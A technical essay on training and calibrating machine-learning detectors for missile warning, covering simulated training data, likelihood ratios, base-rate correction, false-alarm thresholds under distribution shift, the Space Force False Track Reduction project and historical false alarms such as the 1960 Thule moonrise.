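The classifier also needs examples that are not attacks. Peacetime data provide plenty of real ones. But if all the attacks are simulated and all the other examples are real, any difference between the simulator's output and the sensor's also separates the two classes.

Such differences can be easy to detect. Liiv, Soodla and colleagues compared real thermal images with synthetic ones in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026). The real cameras had stretched the contrast of each scene, which left regular spikes and gaps in the distribution of brightness values, while the synthetic images had a smooth distribution. A classifier trained on real peacetime data and simulated attacks that differed in this way could get a perfect score by looking for the gaps. It would then dismiss a real attack, because data from a real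 sensor would have the gaps too.

One remedy is to insert simulated plumes into real recordings, so both classes share the same backgrounds and sensor quirks. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) describes a program that generates images of closely spaced targets from real infrared satellite backgrounds. The inserted plume can still look artificial, but the classifier can no longer infer the label from the rest of the image.

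Alternatively, engineers can simulate the non-attack examples too. This removes the telltale difference between real and simulated data in training, but the classifier is not given real backgrounds until it is in use. Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues (2026), in *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2*, had to simulate their training data because their satellite had not yet flown. They converted another satellite's images into simulated Φsat-2 images and trained software on them to find algae, oil and sediment at sea. On the first real images, the software flagged large areas of normal sea, and its classifier labelled most of them as sediment. The real brightness values were on a different scale from the simulated ones, and the new camera showed much finer detail.

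After retraining on 16 real images, each stage of the software had an F1 score above 94 per cent on eight others. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of alarms that are correct. The test was lenient about areas that were hard to label. Even so, a few real images fixed most of the problem, and missile-warning engineers have decades of real background data to train on.

### What the score estimates

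During training, the classifier gives each example $x$ a score $c(x)$ between 0 and 1. The usual penalty is $-\log c(x)$ if the example is an attack and $-\log(1-c(x))$ if it isn't. Suppose that among all the training examples that look like $x$, a share $a$ are attacks. The average penalty for those examples is

$$-a\log c-(1-a)\log(1-c)$$

which is smallest when $c=a$. A well-trained classifier therefore reports the share of attacks among similar training examples. If the training set has equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks, then

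$$\frac{c(x)}{1-c(x)}=\frac{p(x\mid\text{simulated attack})}{p(x\mid\text{non-attack data})}$$

The right-hand side is the likelihood ratio. Suppose a certain kind of track makes up 19.8 per cent of the simulated attacks and 0.2 per cent of the non-attack data. In a training set with 10,000 of each, 1,980 attacks and 20 non-attacks have this kind of track. The classifier outputs an attack probability of 1,980 out of 2,000, or 99 per cent, and the likelihood ratio is 19.8 divided by 0.2, or 99.

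Unlike a density score, the ratio doesn't depend on the scale of measurement. It also handles the failing sensor's garbled track correctly. Because the track is equally common in peacetime and during an attack, it scores 50 per cent, which counts neither for nor against an attack.

Training on simulated attacks works only if the simulations include failing sensors. If the builders simulate every attack with perfect sensors, garbled tracks appear only in the non-attack data, and the classifier learns to treat them as evidence against an attack. It might then dismiss a real attack that a faulty sensor recorded.

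### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

In 1933, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the likelihood ratio is the best possible score for choosing between two fully specified explanations. Let $\alpha$ be the highest false-alarm rate that a government will accept, and raise an alarm whenever

$$\frac{p(x\mid\text{attack})}{p(x\mid\text{no attack})}>k$$

with $k$ set so that the false-alarm rate is exactly $\alpha$. The lemma states that no other rule with a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ or less has a higher detection rate.

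The proof assumes a fixed limit on false alarms. Adding a kind of observation to the alarm list increases both detections and false alarms, and the likelihood ratio is the number of detections added per false alarm. Detections are therefore highest when the list starts with the kinds of observation that have the highest ratio and works down until false alarms reach the limit.

The guarantee depends on having the right probabilities. In this invented example, each observation is a launch pattern, and the government accepts false alarms on 1 per cent of non-attack patterns.

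| Launch pattern | Non-attack data | Simulated attacks | Likelihood ratio | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large salvo | 0.1% | 60% | 600 | 10% |
| A few missiles from unusual places | 0.9% | 30% | 33 | 10% |
| Satellite launch, then a braking burn | 0.9% | 1% | 1.1 | 70% |
| Anything else | 98.1% | 9% | 0.09 | 10% |

In the simulations, the best rule raises an alarm for large salvos and for a few missiles from unusual places. It reaches the 1 per cent limit on false alarms and detects 90 per cent of the simulated attacks. If real attacks are distributed as in the last column, the same rule detects only 20 per cent of them. A rule that raised an alarm for large salvos and braking burns would detect 80 per cent, with the same false-alarm rate.

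The false-alarm rate stays at 1 per cent however wrong the simulated attacks are, because it depends only on the non-attack data.

Real training sets also mix many scenarios, and someone has to decide how many examples of each to include. If scenario $i$ makes up a share $w_i$ of the simulated attacks, the classifier learns

$$p(x\mid\text{simulated attack})=\sum_i w_i\,p_i(x)$$

The lemma then guarantees the best detection rate averaged over this mixture. A classifier trained mostly on huge salvos may achieve that average by sacrificing detection of small attacks. The mixture weights express a judgement about what an adversary is likely to do.

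### Correcting for how common attacks are

A score of 99 per cent from a classifier trained on equal numbers doesn't mean that the observation is 99 per cent likely to be an attack. It would mean that only if half of all observations in use were attacks. To correct the score, multiply the likelihood ratio by the real odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid x)}{P(\text{no attack}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid\text{attack})}{p(x\mid\text{no attack})}\times\frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{no attack})}$$

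For tracks, Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, gives an official figure of about 1,200 false alarms for every real event in American missile warning. The article is about a Space Force classifier that learns from recorded tracks. Suppose engineers had trained a track classifier on equal numbers of real and false tracks, and it gives a new track a 99 per cent probability of being real. Corrected for the ratio of false alarms to real events, the odds are 99 × 1/1,200, or about 0.083 to 1, a probability of about 8 per cent. For the corrected probability to reach 99 per cent, the likelihood ratio would have to be 118,800.

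"Real" here means that a missile or rocket caused the track. Nobody has a frequency for nuclear attacks to put into the formula. If one launch pattern in a million were an attack, a likelihood ratio of 99 would give a probability of about 0.01 per cent, and at one in a billion the probability would be a thousand times smaller. An analyst might reasonably assume a much higher frequency during a war between nuclear powers than in a quiet month, but that would be a political judgement that can't be made from the sensor data.

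The correction does not change the order in which the classifier ranks observations. Engineers can therefore set an alarm threshold from the false-alarm rate without knowing how common attacks are. That frequency matters when someone reads the score as a probability.

### Scores far from the training data

A classifier trained on two classes has to divide its confidence between them, even when an observation belongs to neither. The simplest case has one feature, measured in standard deviations. Let the non-attack data follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the simulated attacks an equally wide one centred on 2. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is then a straight line:

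$$\log\frac{p(x\mid\text{simulated attack})}{p(x\mid\text{non-attack data})}=2x-2$$

The classifier assigns a typical simulated attack, at $x=2$, an 88 per cent probability of being an attack. It assigns a much higher probability to an observation at $x=10$, with odds of about 66 million to 1 in favour of an attack, even though that observation lies eight standard deviations from the average simulated attack.

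The calculation is correct only if these are the only two explanations, in which case an attack is the less implausible one. Suppose a new sensor fault affects one observation in a million and scatters its readings evenly over a range of 100 units. At $x=10$, the fault would be about four million times as likely as an attack, even if half of all other observations were attacks. The classifier does not account for the fault because its training data contained no examples of it.

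Similarly, the classifier gives an observation at $x=-10$ odds of more than a billion to one against an attack, though this observation is just as unlike the training data. An anomaly detector trained on the non-attack data would flag both observations.

Many neural networks behave like this straight line. Their units divide the input space into regions and make the output linear within each one, and the outermost regions extend forever. In most directions, the network's confidence therefore approaches 100 per cent for one class or the other as the input moves away from the training data. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, instead gives a very remote observation whatever score it learned at the edge of its data. Hruby and Miller warn of "brittle failure", in which an AI system fails catastrophically in a situation that its training did not cover. Such a failure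 is harder to notice when the system reports high confidence.

Engineers can add unusual examples, such as simulated sensor faults, to the non-attack data so that the classifier learns to give them low scores. This helps with the faults the engineers think of and with similar ones.

### From synthetic training to real images

Engineers can test the simulator before they test the classifier. *GURU* (2026), a paper on software for satellite operations, describes re-simulating 1,626 past manoeuvres by 19 satellites. Tracking data for 607 of the manoeuvres made it possible to compare the simulated orbits with the observed ones. Missile engineers could similarly compare simulated launches with recorded test launches.

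In the test closest to missile warning, Ray, Conlon and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier and a false-data filter for infrared satellites on synthetic data (*Intelligent Decision Support for Target Tracking Analysis and Characterization*). Six Space Force satellite operators then tried the system on a simulated live feed. The operators and the software together identified the data more accurately than the software did alone. Because the feed was also simulated, the test couldn't reveal errors in the simulation.

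For that, one has to look at fields where the target exists and someone has photographed it. Liiv and colleagues created 20,000 synthetic thermal images of small drones. An image generator made the backgrounds, and the researchers added glowing 3D models of drones, blur and noise. They trained several detectors and tested them on 3,000 real images. The results for the largest version of RF-DETR, their best-performing detector, were:

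| Training images | Strict score | Lenient score | Share of drones found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 synthetic | 0.463 | 0.880 | 80% |
| 100 real | 0.698 | 0.972 | 93% |
| 20,000 synthetic, then 100 real | 0.713 | 0.976 | 95% |

Both scores run from 0 to 1 and rise with more correct detections and fewer wrong ones. Under the lenient score, a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half, while the strict score also depends on how tightly the box fits. Much of the synthetic-only model's deficit on the strict score therefore comes from loose boxes, which matter less to someone who only needs to know that an object is there. But the model also missed one drone in five, compared with about one in fourteen for the model trained on 100 real images.

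The researchers traced the gap to physics missing from their synthetic images. Real drones heat unevenly, while the synthetic ones were nearly uniform silhouettes. A measure of sharp brightness changes within the drones was more than four times as high for the real ones. The synthetic backgrounds were not physically accurate either, so a tool like ASSET might do better. However, the synthetic drones came from the same three product lines as those in the test, and the builders of an attack simulator can't count on knowing their target that well.

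The experiment provides little evidence about false alarms, because every test image contained a drone. Liiv and colleagues added nearly 20,000 ordinary photographs of birds to the synthetic training set as examples of flying objects that are not drones. The largest RF-DETR's strict score rose to 0.522, but its lenient score fell to 0.839 and the share of drones it found fell to 73 per cent. The test images contained no birds, so the test could not show whether the model had become better at ignoring them.

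An older experiment, *SIMPL* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021), did measure false alarms. The researchers placed 3D models of aircraft on real satellite photographs and trained a separate detector for each of seven types. At one false alarm per square kilometre, the detectors found between 27 and 100 per cent of the real aircraft, depending on the type. The lowest figure is probably due more to that type being hard to detect than to poor simulation, because a detector trained on 50 real examples of it found only 25 per cent. For another type, a detector trained on synthetic images found 65 per cent, while one trained on 150 real examples found 80 per cent. These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because the researchers used the test images to choose the colours and sizes of their synthetic aircraft.

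Synthetic images thus seem to be worth a modest number of real ones, and they are most useful when added to real images. Clement, Schoen and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Data and Hierarchical Object Detection in Overhead Imagery*, cite a helicopter detector whose detection rate rose from 30 to 60 per cent with the help of simulated images. They also propose using two models to limit the reliance on simulation. One learns a broad class, such as boats, from real images of related types, and the other learns from synthetic images to pick out the rare type, such as tugboats. This design outperformed a single detector in their tests.

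Missile warning could be divided in a similar way, with one model learning to recognise plumes and tracks from real launches and another judging launch patterns. Only the second model would need simulated attacks, and nobody could supply even 100 real examples for it.

### Staged attacks on a live reactor

The closest analogue to the launch-pattern problem comes from Purdue University's research reactor, PUR-1. For *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (2025), Dahm, Vasili and colleagues had months of recordings from normal operation but none of real attacks, so they staged some attacks and simulated others by editing recordings. They flooded the reactor's network with up to 24,000 data packets a second, compared with about 30 normally. To imitate false data, they copied normal readings over the true ones. In other recordings, they changed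 a signal so that it looked as if someone had pressed the shutdown button and the reactor had kept running.

They trained three random forests on these data. The first used 67 reactor signals to separate normal from abnormal operation. The second used 11 network signals to detect floods. The third classified abnormal cases by whether false data or something else had caused them.

Dahm and colleagues also varied the balance of the training data. With logistic regression, a simpler classifier, training on more than about ten normal examples for each abnormal one eliminated false alarms but caused more missed attacks. This follows from the correction for class frequency, because extra normal examples lower every score and fewer observations then exceed a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold of a model trained on balanced data should have about the same effect.

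The forests were almost perfect on familiar kinds of attack. The model for abnormal operation missed 6 of 1,252 abnormal cases and raised no false alarms on 37,560 normal ones, and the other two models made no mistakes. But each case was a 20-second stretch of data that started one second after the previous one, so neighbouring cases shared 19 seconds. If the researchers divided the cases at random, the test set contained near-copies of training examples, which would have made the test easier.

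They then tested the models on a combination absent from training, a flood together with false data on two channels they had not falsified before. The flood model again made no mistakes. The model for abnormal operation still raised no false alarms but missed 361 of 1,540 abnormal cases, or 23 per cent. The model for false data gave that label to every case, including all 5,981 with another cause as well as the 1,541 with false data, so its label no longer carried any information.

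## How often each method raises false alarms

The Purdue model for abnormal operation raised no false alarms on 37,560 normal cases. But a new case began every second, so if the cases were consecutive, they covered only about ten hours. A model that averages one false alarm a day would probably raise none in ten hours. False alarms in missile warning must be far rarer than one a day, and showing that a model meets that standard requires a much longer test.

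### Setting the threshold from peacetime data

Engineers can set the threshold, and with it the false-alarm rate, in the same way for both methods. They run the trained model on peacetime data held out of training and sort the scores. If they will accept one false alarm per 1,000 observations, they put the threshold where only 1 score in 1,000 lies above it. This is called quantile thresholding. *FourStat* (2026), a paper on anomalies in time series, describes a version that uses scores from the training data. That version is riskier because a model usually fits its training data better than new data, which makes an anomaly detector's threshold too low.

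An attack classifier needs simulated attacks for training but not for setting its threshold, so decades of real recordings help both methods. With thresholds set this way, an anomaly detector and an attack classifier raise false alarms equally often as long as the background stays the same. The better method is then the one that detects more attacks, which can't be determined from peacetime data.

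Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl (2023), in *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?*, argue that detectors should be compared at the false-alarm rate their users need, because the AUC gives equal weight to every threshold, including many nobody would use. Experts on anti-virus software told them that users tolerate about one false alarm per 10,000 observations, or fewer. A missile-warning system with that rate would raise a false alarm about every 15 months if it observed 8,000 infrared events a year, the count for 2014.

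Škvára and colleagues also found that such comparisons are uninformative when the anomalies used differ from those the detector is later applied to. One measure they studied, the volume of feature space that the detector treats as normal, requires no anomalies. Of two detectors with the same false-alarm rate, the one with the smaller volume encloses normal data more tightly and leaves less room for an anomaly to be mistaken for normal. The volume is hard to estimate when there are many features.

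A conformal p-value expresses the same calibration as a number for each new observation. Let $s$ be the new score and $s_1,\dots,s_n$ the scores of $n$ peacetime observations kept out of training. Then

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i: s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}$$

Suppose the archive holds 80,000 events, and seven of them scored at least as high as the new one. The p-value is 8 divided by 80,001, or about 1 in 10,000. If the new event is ordinary, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering an alarm set to go off at p-values of 1 in 10,000 or less. This holds for any model, even a bad one, and for any distribution of scores.

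The guarantee requires the observations to be exchangeable, which means shuffling the old and new events would not change their joint probability. A new sensor or a war breaks that assumption. The guarantee also holds only on average over the archives engineers might have collected, so the false-alarm rate for their particular archive may be somewhat higher or lower.

Without further assumptions, engineers can't set a false-alarm rate much lower than one false alarm in the time the archive covers. With 80,000 events collected over ten years, the p-value can't fall below 1 in 80,001. At 8,000 events a year, that amounts to about one false alarm in ten years.

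Taking more observations per year doesn't remove this limit. Scores from overlapping time windows are highly correlated because they share data (*Data-Driven Threshold Machine*, 2016), and scores from consecutive satellite images are correlated too. A glint that lasts ten minutes appears in 60 SBIRS images and may produce 60 high scores, but it is only one piece of evidence about glints. For very rare alarms, the number of years recorded is a better measure of the evidence than the number of images.

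### How rare false alarms need to be

Assume, purely for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack in any year is 1 in 1,000. If a detector catches every attack and raises $f$ false alarms a year, the chance that a given alarm is real is

$$P(\text{attack}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{0.001}{0.001+f}$$

| Average time between false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.008% |
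| 1 year | 0.1% |
| 10 years | 1% |
| 100 years | 9% |
| 1,000 years | 50% |
| 10,000 years | 91% |

If we assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of attack each year, an alarm is as likely to be true as false only when false alarms occur about once in 1,000 years. If we assume a 1 in 100 chance, a false alarm rate of about once in 100 years is low enough.

Suppose that during a crisis a warning officer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of attack in a particular week. A detector that averages one false alarm a year raises about 0.019 a week, so an alarm that week has a 34 per cent chance of being real, but only if the crisis doesn't also make false alarms more frequent.

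To show directly that a detector meets the 1,000-year standard, engineers would have to wait. If false alarms occur at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year, the chance of seeing none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. For 95 per cent confidence, the test must be long enough that a detector with exactly one false alarm per 1,000 years would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing:

$$e^{-T/1000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad T=1000\ln 20\approx 3{,}000\text{ years}$$

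If one false alarm occurs during the test, the test must cover about 4,700 years. American satellites have watched for missiles since the 1970s. Even 50 years of recordings without a false alarm would only show, with the same confidence, that the rate is below one every 17 years, but the historical record includes several false attack warnings.

Officers and radar also check the detector's alarms. If together they dismissed 999 of every 1,000 false alarms, a detector that raised one false alarm a year would produce a false attack warning only once in 1,000 years. Testing the whole chain directly would still take 3,000 years.

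Engineers can estimate the rate of much rarer false alarms if they assume that two sensors fail independently. If an infrared satellite and a radar each raise one false alarm a year at unrelated times, the two will fall within ten minutes of each other about once in 26,000 years. This estimate needs only a few years of data on each sensor. Physicists with two detectors estimate the rate of such coincidences by shifting one detector's data in time. The estimate will be too low if a single cause can trigger false alarms in both sensors, such as a shared software fault or a real launch that both mistake for an attack.

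### Extrapolating beyond the archive

Extreme value theory is another way to work around the limit of the archive, because it estimates the probability of events more extreme than any seen before (*Accurate and fast anomaly detection in industrial processes and IoT environments*, 2024). In the usual version, called peaks over threshold, engineers pick a high preliminary threshold $u$ and study only the scores above it. A theorem from the 1970s shows that, for most common distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high $u$ approximately follow a family of curves called the generalized Pareto distribution. Engineers can instead fit a related family to the highest score in each block of time, such as each month.

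The generalized Pareto distribution has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$. To make alarms $r$ times rarer than scores above $u$, engineers set the final threshold at

$$z=u+\frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left(r^{\xi}-1\right)$$

or at $u+\sigma\ln r$ if $\xi$ is zero. A positive $\xi$ means that very high scores are relatively common, and a negative one means that scores have a maximum.

Suppose 1 event in 100 scores above $u$, which is 80 a year, and the goal is one false alarm in 1,000 years. Alarms must then be 80,000 times rarer than scores above $u$. The threshold must be $4.5\sigma$ above $u$ if $\xi$ is −0.2, $11.3\sigma$ above if $\xi$ is zero, and $42.8\sigma$ above if $\xi$ is 0.2.

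An error in the shape $\xi$ can therefore make false alarms much more frequent. If engineers assume that $\xi$ is zero when it is really 0.2, the detector raises a false alarm about every four and a half years instead of every 1,000. They could easily make that mistake with 30 scores above $u$, because the standard error of $\xi$ is then about 0.2. Ten years of data would give 800 such scores and a standard error of about 0.035. Even then, engineers could estimate zero when the true $\xi$ is 0.07, and false alarms would come about every 50 years. Engineers can get more scores by lowering $u$, but *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) warns that this includes scores that don't belong to the tail, which biases the fit.

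Missile warning needs far lower false-alarm rates than published tests have covered. One false alarm in 1,000 years, at 8,000 events a year, is a rate of 1 in 8 million. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) applies the method to spacecraft data with at least 30 scores above $u$ and a target false-alarm rate of 1 in 100, which it says is not guaranteed. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), on monitoring data streams, notes that the method can in principle reach rates too low to measure directly from the archive, but tests it only at 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000.

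Another problem is that the curve extrapolates from the high scores in the archive, most of which may come from glints and fires. A hardware fault that generates imaginary missiles has a different cause, so those scores can't be used to estimate how often such faults will occur, even with more data of the same kind.

### Keeping the rate constant

All these thresholds assume that the background stays the same. When a threshold is far out in the tail, even a small change in the background can change the false alarm rate a lot. The noise power in a simple radar receiver follows an exponential distribution, so a threshold of 13.8 times the average noise gives one false alarm per million measurements. If the noise doubles and the threshold isn't changed, the rate rises to one per thousand.

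Long before machine learning, radar engineers used constant-false-alarm-rate (CFAR) detection to keep the rate of false alarms steady as noise changed. The radar estimates the noise around each point from neighbouring points and sets the threshold at a multiple of that estimate, so the threshold rises and falls with the noise. The method assumes that the neighbours have the same kind of background as the point itself, which isn't true at a coastline. Echoes from other missiles nearby can also raise the noise estimate and hide a target, which is a problem in a large attack.

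Sometimes a formula can do the same job. Suppose a detector looks for a constant signal in a series of noisy readings $x_1,\dots,x_N$. One good score is

$$T(x)=\frac{\left(\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{\sum_i x_i^2}$$

If the noise amplitude doubles, the numerator and denominator both grow fourfold, so the score of a noise-only series doesn't change. A fixed threshold therefore gives the same false-alarm rate at any noise level.

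An ordinary neural network has no such property. Diskin, Beer and colleagues (2022), in *CFARnet*, trained one to have it. They simulated many background settings, such as different noise levels, and generated several examples from each. During training, they added a penalty to the usual classification loss:

$$\text{loss}=\text{classification loss}+\lambda\sum_{z,z'}d\bigl(T_z,T_{z'}\bigr)$$

Here $T_z$ is the set of scores the network gives to target-free examples from setting $z$, and $d$ measures how different two sets of scores are. The weight $\lambda$ determines how much accuracy the engineers will give up for a steadier false-alarm rate.

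CFARnet was tested on three simulated detection problems. In the first, an ordinary network was about as accurate as CFARnet, but its false-alarm rate changed with the noise level, while CFARnet's was nearly constant. A classical method did as well as CFARnet but took 25 milliseconds to score 10,000 examples, while CFARnet took 0.8 milliseconds. In the other two problems, CFARnet was slightly less accurate than the ordinary network in any one setting, but it detected the most targets when the false-alarm rate had to stay below 1 per cent in every setting.

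The method suits attack classifiers because their builders already have a simulator in which they can vary clouds, sun angle and sensor noise. It can't protect against changes the builders didn't simulate. Diskin and colleagues also report that very low false-alarm rates are still difficult to achieve and require large batches of training examples. At 8,000 events a year, their 1 per cent limit would mean 80 false alarms.

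### How each method responds to a new background

The two methods differ most when the background changes and nobody has reset the threshold. Take two features of normal observations that vary independently around zero, each with a standard deviation of 1. Let the simulated attacks have the same spread and lie four standard deviations away on the first feature. The anomaly detector scores distance from zero in any direction, while the classifier's score depends only on the first feature. Both thresholds start at one false alarm per 1,000 observations. Then something shifts all normal readings by two standard deviations:

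| Direction of the shift | Anomaly detector, false alarms per 1,000 | Attack classifier, false alarms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1 | 1 |
| Towards the simulated attacks | 63 | 138 |
| Along the second feature | 63 | 1 |
| Away from the simulated attacks | 63 | Almost none |

The anomaly detector raises more false alarms after any shift in normal activity, but the classifier does so only when the shift makes normal activity look more like the simulated attacks. In this example, such a shift causes the classifier to raise more false alarms than the anomaly detector.

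The classifier's lack of false alarms in the bottom row can hide a serious failure. If a new sensor causes the shift, it will also shift the readings from a real attack. The classifier's detection rate for attacks like the simulated ones then falls from 82 to 14 per cent, and without false alarms, engineers have no sign that anything is wrong. The anomaly detector's extra false alarms would at least prompt someone to check the sensor.

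According to Breaking Defense (2026), the Space Force plans about 30 missile-warning satellites in medium orbit and expects to launch the first nine in early 2027. GAO reports that the Space Development Agency aims to update the technology of its low-orbit satellites frequently. The archive for each new sensor design starts empty, and a few years of recordings support only modest claims about its false-alarm rate. Engineers could convert old SBIRS recordings into simulated images from the new sensor, but such conversions can be far off, as the first real images from Φsat-2 showed.

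Software can change the background without a new satellite. SciTec (2025) says the processing software it developed for FORGE uses machine learning throughout and has greatly increased the system's sensitivity. John Stengel, a director at Northrop Grumman, told the defence news site C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

Space launches are also becoming more frequent. *U.S. Space Force Targets Launch Surge And Space Control Growth* (Aviation Week, 2026) reports that the Space Force expects Cape Canaveral to support about 1,200 launches a year by 2036. Even if each launch is no more likely than before to cause a false alarm, more launches mean more false alarms a year under either method. The number of launches that happen close together would grow even faster. If launches happened at random times, two would fall within ten minutes of each other about once in five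 years at 100 launches a year, and 27 times a year at 1,200. Real launches follow schedules, so these figures are only a guide, but a launch-pattern detector that treats two launches in ten minutes as highly unusual would need a new threshold. A classifier trained on attacks disguised as satellite launches would also have trouble with the additional launches.

### A distant war

A war between other countries can suddenly change the background activity. On 13 April 2024, Iran launched about 300 missiles and drones at Israel. Until then, American crews had mostly handled single launches, though barrages had become more common since 2020, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning*. Colonel Ernest Schmitt, whose unit tracked the missiles, called the volume unprecedented, and one officer spoke of hearing the alert tone 300 times.

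The tracks came from real missiles, so a track classifier would have been right to label them as missiles. A launch-pattern detector would have been more likely to raise a false alarm. The barrage was larger than anything in the archive, so an anomaly detector that counted launches would almost certainly have raised an alarm. An attack classifier that relied on the number of missiles might have reported a nuclear attack. If it also used the predicted points of impact, and all the simulated attacks in its training data fell on the United States, it would probably have given the barrage a low score.

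In October 2024, Iran attacked again, this time with about 200 missiles, nearly all of them ballistic. An anomaly detector retrained after April would have had one comparable barrage in its training data. If it used a robust method that discards patterns seen only once, it would have ignored that barrage and raised the alarm again. April's barrage would have been a valuable non-attack example for a classifier, although giving it too much weight could teach the classifier that large salvos are harmless.

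The crews adapted within six months. *‘Even Better’*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes how they built new training scenarios from the April data and received software updates. *Seconds Matter* (Ayre, 2026), an official profile of a missile-warning officer, credits that officer's team with cutting processing times in October by more than 38 per cent.

Some methods reset their thresholds automatically. The extreme-value method for spacecraft telemetry changes its threshold by at most 5 per cent with each new window of data. One unusual window therefore has little effect, but the threshold can still double in 15 windows. An adversary could raise the threshold before an attack by increasing activity gradually.

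War can also damage the sensors. Defense One's *Iran war reveals protection of space assets on bases has to 'evolve'* (2026) reports that Iran deliberately attacked American radars in 2026, and that the head of US Space Command said Iran had hit key ones. Losing a radar changes the data that reach a detector and may also remove the second sensor that would have exposed a false alarm.

In the earlier example, an alarm during a crisis had a 34 per cent chance of being real. If a war makes false alarms ten times as frequent, that chance drops to 5 per cent.

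### The False Track Reduction project

In 2022, a team led by Anita McCorvey at Space Systems Command won an internal competition with a missile-warning proposal called False Track Reduction using Machine Learning. Sodders reports that Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The team expected new satellites and conflicts abroad to increase the number.

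The software is a classifier trained on real examples of both classes, so it is neither an anomaly detector nor an attack classifier. It compares dozens of features of each track. In a proof-of-concept study with more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it cut false tracks by 80 per cent without discarding a real event. Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, gives the same figure for tracks from the geosynchronous SBIRS satellites. Northrop Grumman's product page, *Ground Systems*, gives 70 per cent.

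An 80 per cent cut would reduce the crews' load from about 217 potential events a day to about 43. It would do less to make any single track credible. If every real track and a fifth of the false ones get through, a surviving track has a likelihood ratio of 5, and the number of false tracks for each real one falls from 1,200 to 240. Most of the false tracks would never have become false attack warnings, so the trial doesn't show how much rarer such warnings would be.

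The trial's perfect result on real events is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it may rest on only about 83 of them. The published account doesn't give the number, so this estimate assumes that the study's 100,000 tracks included the same proportion of real ones as daily operations. A program with a miss rate of $m$ would catch all 83 with probability $(1-m)^{83}$, which is still about 5 per cent when $m$ is 3.6 per cent. On this estimate, the trial can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 3.6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The Space Force's figures imply about 65 real events a year, so software with that miss rate would miss two or three a year on average.

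The study may have included a larger share of real tracks, which would tighten the limit. The official counts are also hard to reconcile, possibly because the definitions have changed. In 2016, an Air Force colonel said a typical year had over 300 missile events and over 10,000 events of interest, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. If 300 of the 78,000 potential events a year were real, a study with that ratio would have contained about 385 real tracks, and the limit would be 0.8 per cent. However, several missiles from one salvo leave similar tracks, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate launches.

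The consequences of a mistake would depend on what the system does with low-scoring tracks. Sodders describes software that reduces the number of false events operators see. Stengel told C4ISRNET that the system would still show operators a track that didn't look like a real missile and let them decide. Operators could then identify a real missile that had received a low score, but they would have more tracks to examine. Stengel also said that engineers would have to add other countries' new weapons to the training data as they appeared.

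The Space Force planned to accept the software for operational use by March 2025 but does not appear to have announced that it did. Neither Space Systems Command nor SciTec mentioned False Track Reduction when they announced that the Space Force had accepted FORGE. The Space Force may have continued the project under another name or dropped it. If the software is to work with FORGE, engineers will have to recheck its threshold, because a more sensitive system produces different tracks from those in the original trial.

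## Five historical false warnings examined under both methods

Five false attack warnings between 1960 and 1995 are documented well enough to consider how each method would have handled them. Nobody has run either kind of detector on data from these incidents, so the scores discussed below are inferred by assuming that engineers had trained both detectors on the data available the day before each incident.

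The original systems followed rules that people had written. For example, American software in 1980 compared the infrared signatures that satellites detected with those of earlier Soviet launches, according to the US Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980). This was closer to looking up a signature in a catalogue than to anomaly detection or a classifier trained on simulated attacks.

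A detector's output also depends on where it sits between the sensor and the officer's screen. Hart and Goldwater report that between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences about detections that might threaten North America. Four of these led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Two of the four began with real objects: a falling rocket body and four submarine missiles fired in a Soviet exercise. The other two began with errors in NORAD's computers while the sensors were correctly reporting nothing. Such errors would not appear in the input of a model that reads raw sensor data.

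### The Moon over Greenland, 1960

In the autumn of 1960, the US Air Force began operating its first large missile-warning radar station, at Thule in Greenland. Its antennas sent out two fan-shaped beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees above it. A missile would cross the lower beam and then the upper one, and a computer would use the crossings to estimate the missile's path and point of impact.

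On 5 October, only days after the station opened, the Moon rose through the beams. The official historian Thomas Ray writes in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* that it set off alarm level five at NORAD, the highest at the time. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright 2015) reports that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. But the computer predicted no points of impact, and officers treated the alarm as false. Wright notes that some accounts describe the officers as calm, while others describe a sense of panic.

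The radar measures distance by timing its echoes. An echo from the edge of its range, about 2,500 nautical miles away, returns in about 0.03 seconds. The Moon is far beyond that range, and its echo takes about 2.6 seconds to return. By then the radar has sent many more pulses. If the computer matches the echo to the latest pulse, the Moon appears close.

An anomaly detector would probably have given the moonrise a very high score, because it would have had only a few days of recordings to learn from. A few months of recordings would have fixed this, because they would have included many moonrises. By April 1961, a Pentagon research assessment, DDRE (1961), was describing radar echoes from the Moon as numerous and powerful.

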